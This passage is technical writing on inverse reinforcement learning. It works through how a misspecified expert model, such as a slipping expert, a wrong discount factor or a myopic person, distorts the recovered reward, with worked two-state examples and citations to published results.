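econirl's simulated experts are exactly Boltzmann-rational. Suppose instead that an expert knows the best action but slips 10% of the time and picks at random. With two actions, it takes the best one 95% of the time, whether a mistake would cost a penny or a fortune. The inferred gap between the action-values is therefore always $\ln19$, or 2.94. In the two-state example, with unlimited data and Left correctly anchored at zero, Right gets a reward of 2.94 in state 2 and 1.45 in state 1. The true rewards are 1.10 and zero.

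The recovered reward can still lead to the right actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a model based on the softmax of ordinary Q-values, as in deep inverse Q-learning, is robust to many kinds of error in this limited sense. The fitted Q-function ranks actions by how often the expert takes them, so if the most common action is always the best one, the recovered reward has the right optimal policy in the original environment. The maximum causal entropy model, which uses soft values, is less robust, and a model that assumes a perfectly optimal expert is not robust to any error.

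Skalse and Abate's later work asks how far the whole reward can be from the truth, measured by STARC distance. A wrong temperature does no harm, because it only rescales the reward. A wrong discount factor can do a great deal. If the analyst assumes $\hat\gamma$ and the truth is $\gamma$, the data leave open any shaping term $\Phi(s)-\hat\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$, which equals

$$\big(\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]\big)+(\gamma-\hat\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')].$$

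The first part is harmless, but the second acts as a real reward. Since $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny error in the discount factor can make the recovered reward wrong by any amount.

Fixing $\Phi$ with an anchor limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the analyst of the two-state example correctly anchors Left at zero but assumes a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.5. The recovered reward for Right in state 1 is then $\ln2-0.99\ln4$, or $-0.68$, instead of zero. Combined with the same wrong discount factor, this reward still reproduces the expert's choices perfectly, so the analyst can't detect the mistake from held-out demonstrations. If Right then starts to fail half the time, the analyst predicts that the expert will choose it 50% of the time, but the true figure is 59%. An agent that maximizes the recovered reward with the *correct* discount factor would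 go Left from the start.

*Human irrationality* (2021) tested such mismatches on random decision processes and a simulated driving task. The inferred rewards were far worse when the model wrongly assumed a Boltzmann-rational person than when it accounted for the person's irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid walks to a reward at the bottom because a reward at the top is too far away to notice. Assuming Boltzmann rationality implies that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

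Hong and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that a small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the reward, but the worst case requires an adversarially constructed person. Under assumptions they consider mild, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so improving the model also improves the reward. Skalse and Abate object that the result assumes a single best-fitting reward, when shaping produces many that fit equally well, and that it measures error with an ordinary distance between rewards. Choosing one reward by normalization would answer the first objection, but the wrong normalization would introduce its own error.

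Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a single set of demonstrations can't reveal both the reward and the expert's decision rule, even if the learning method favors simple explanations.
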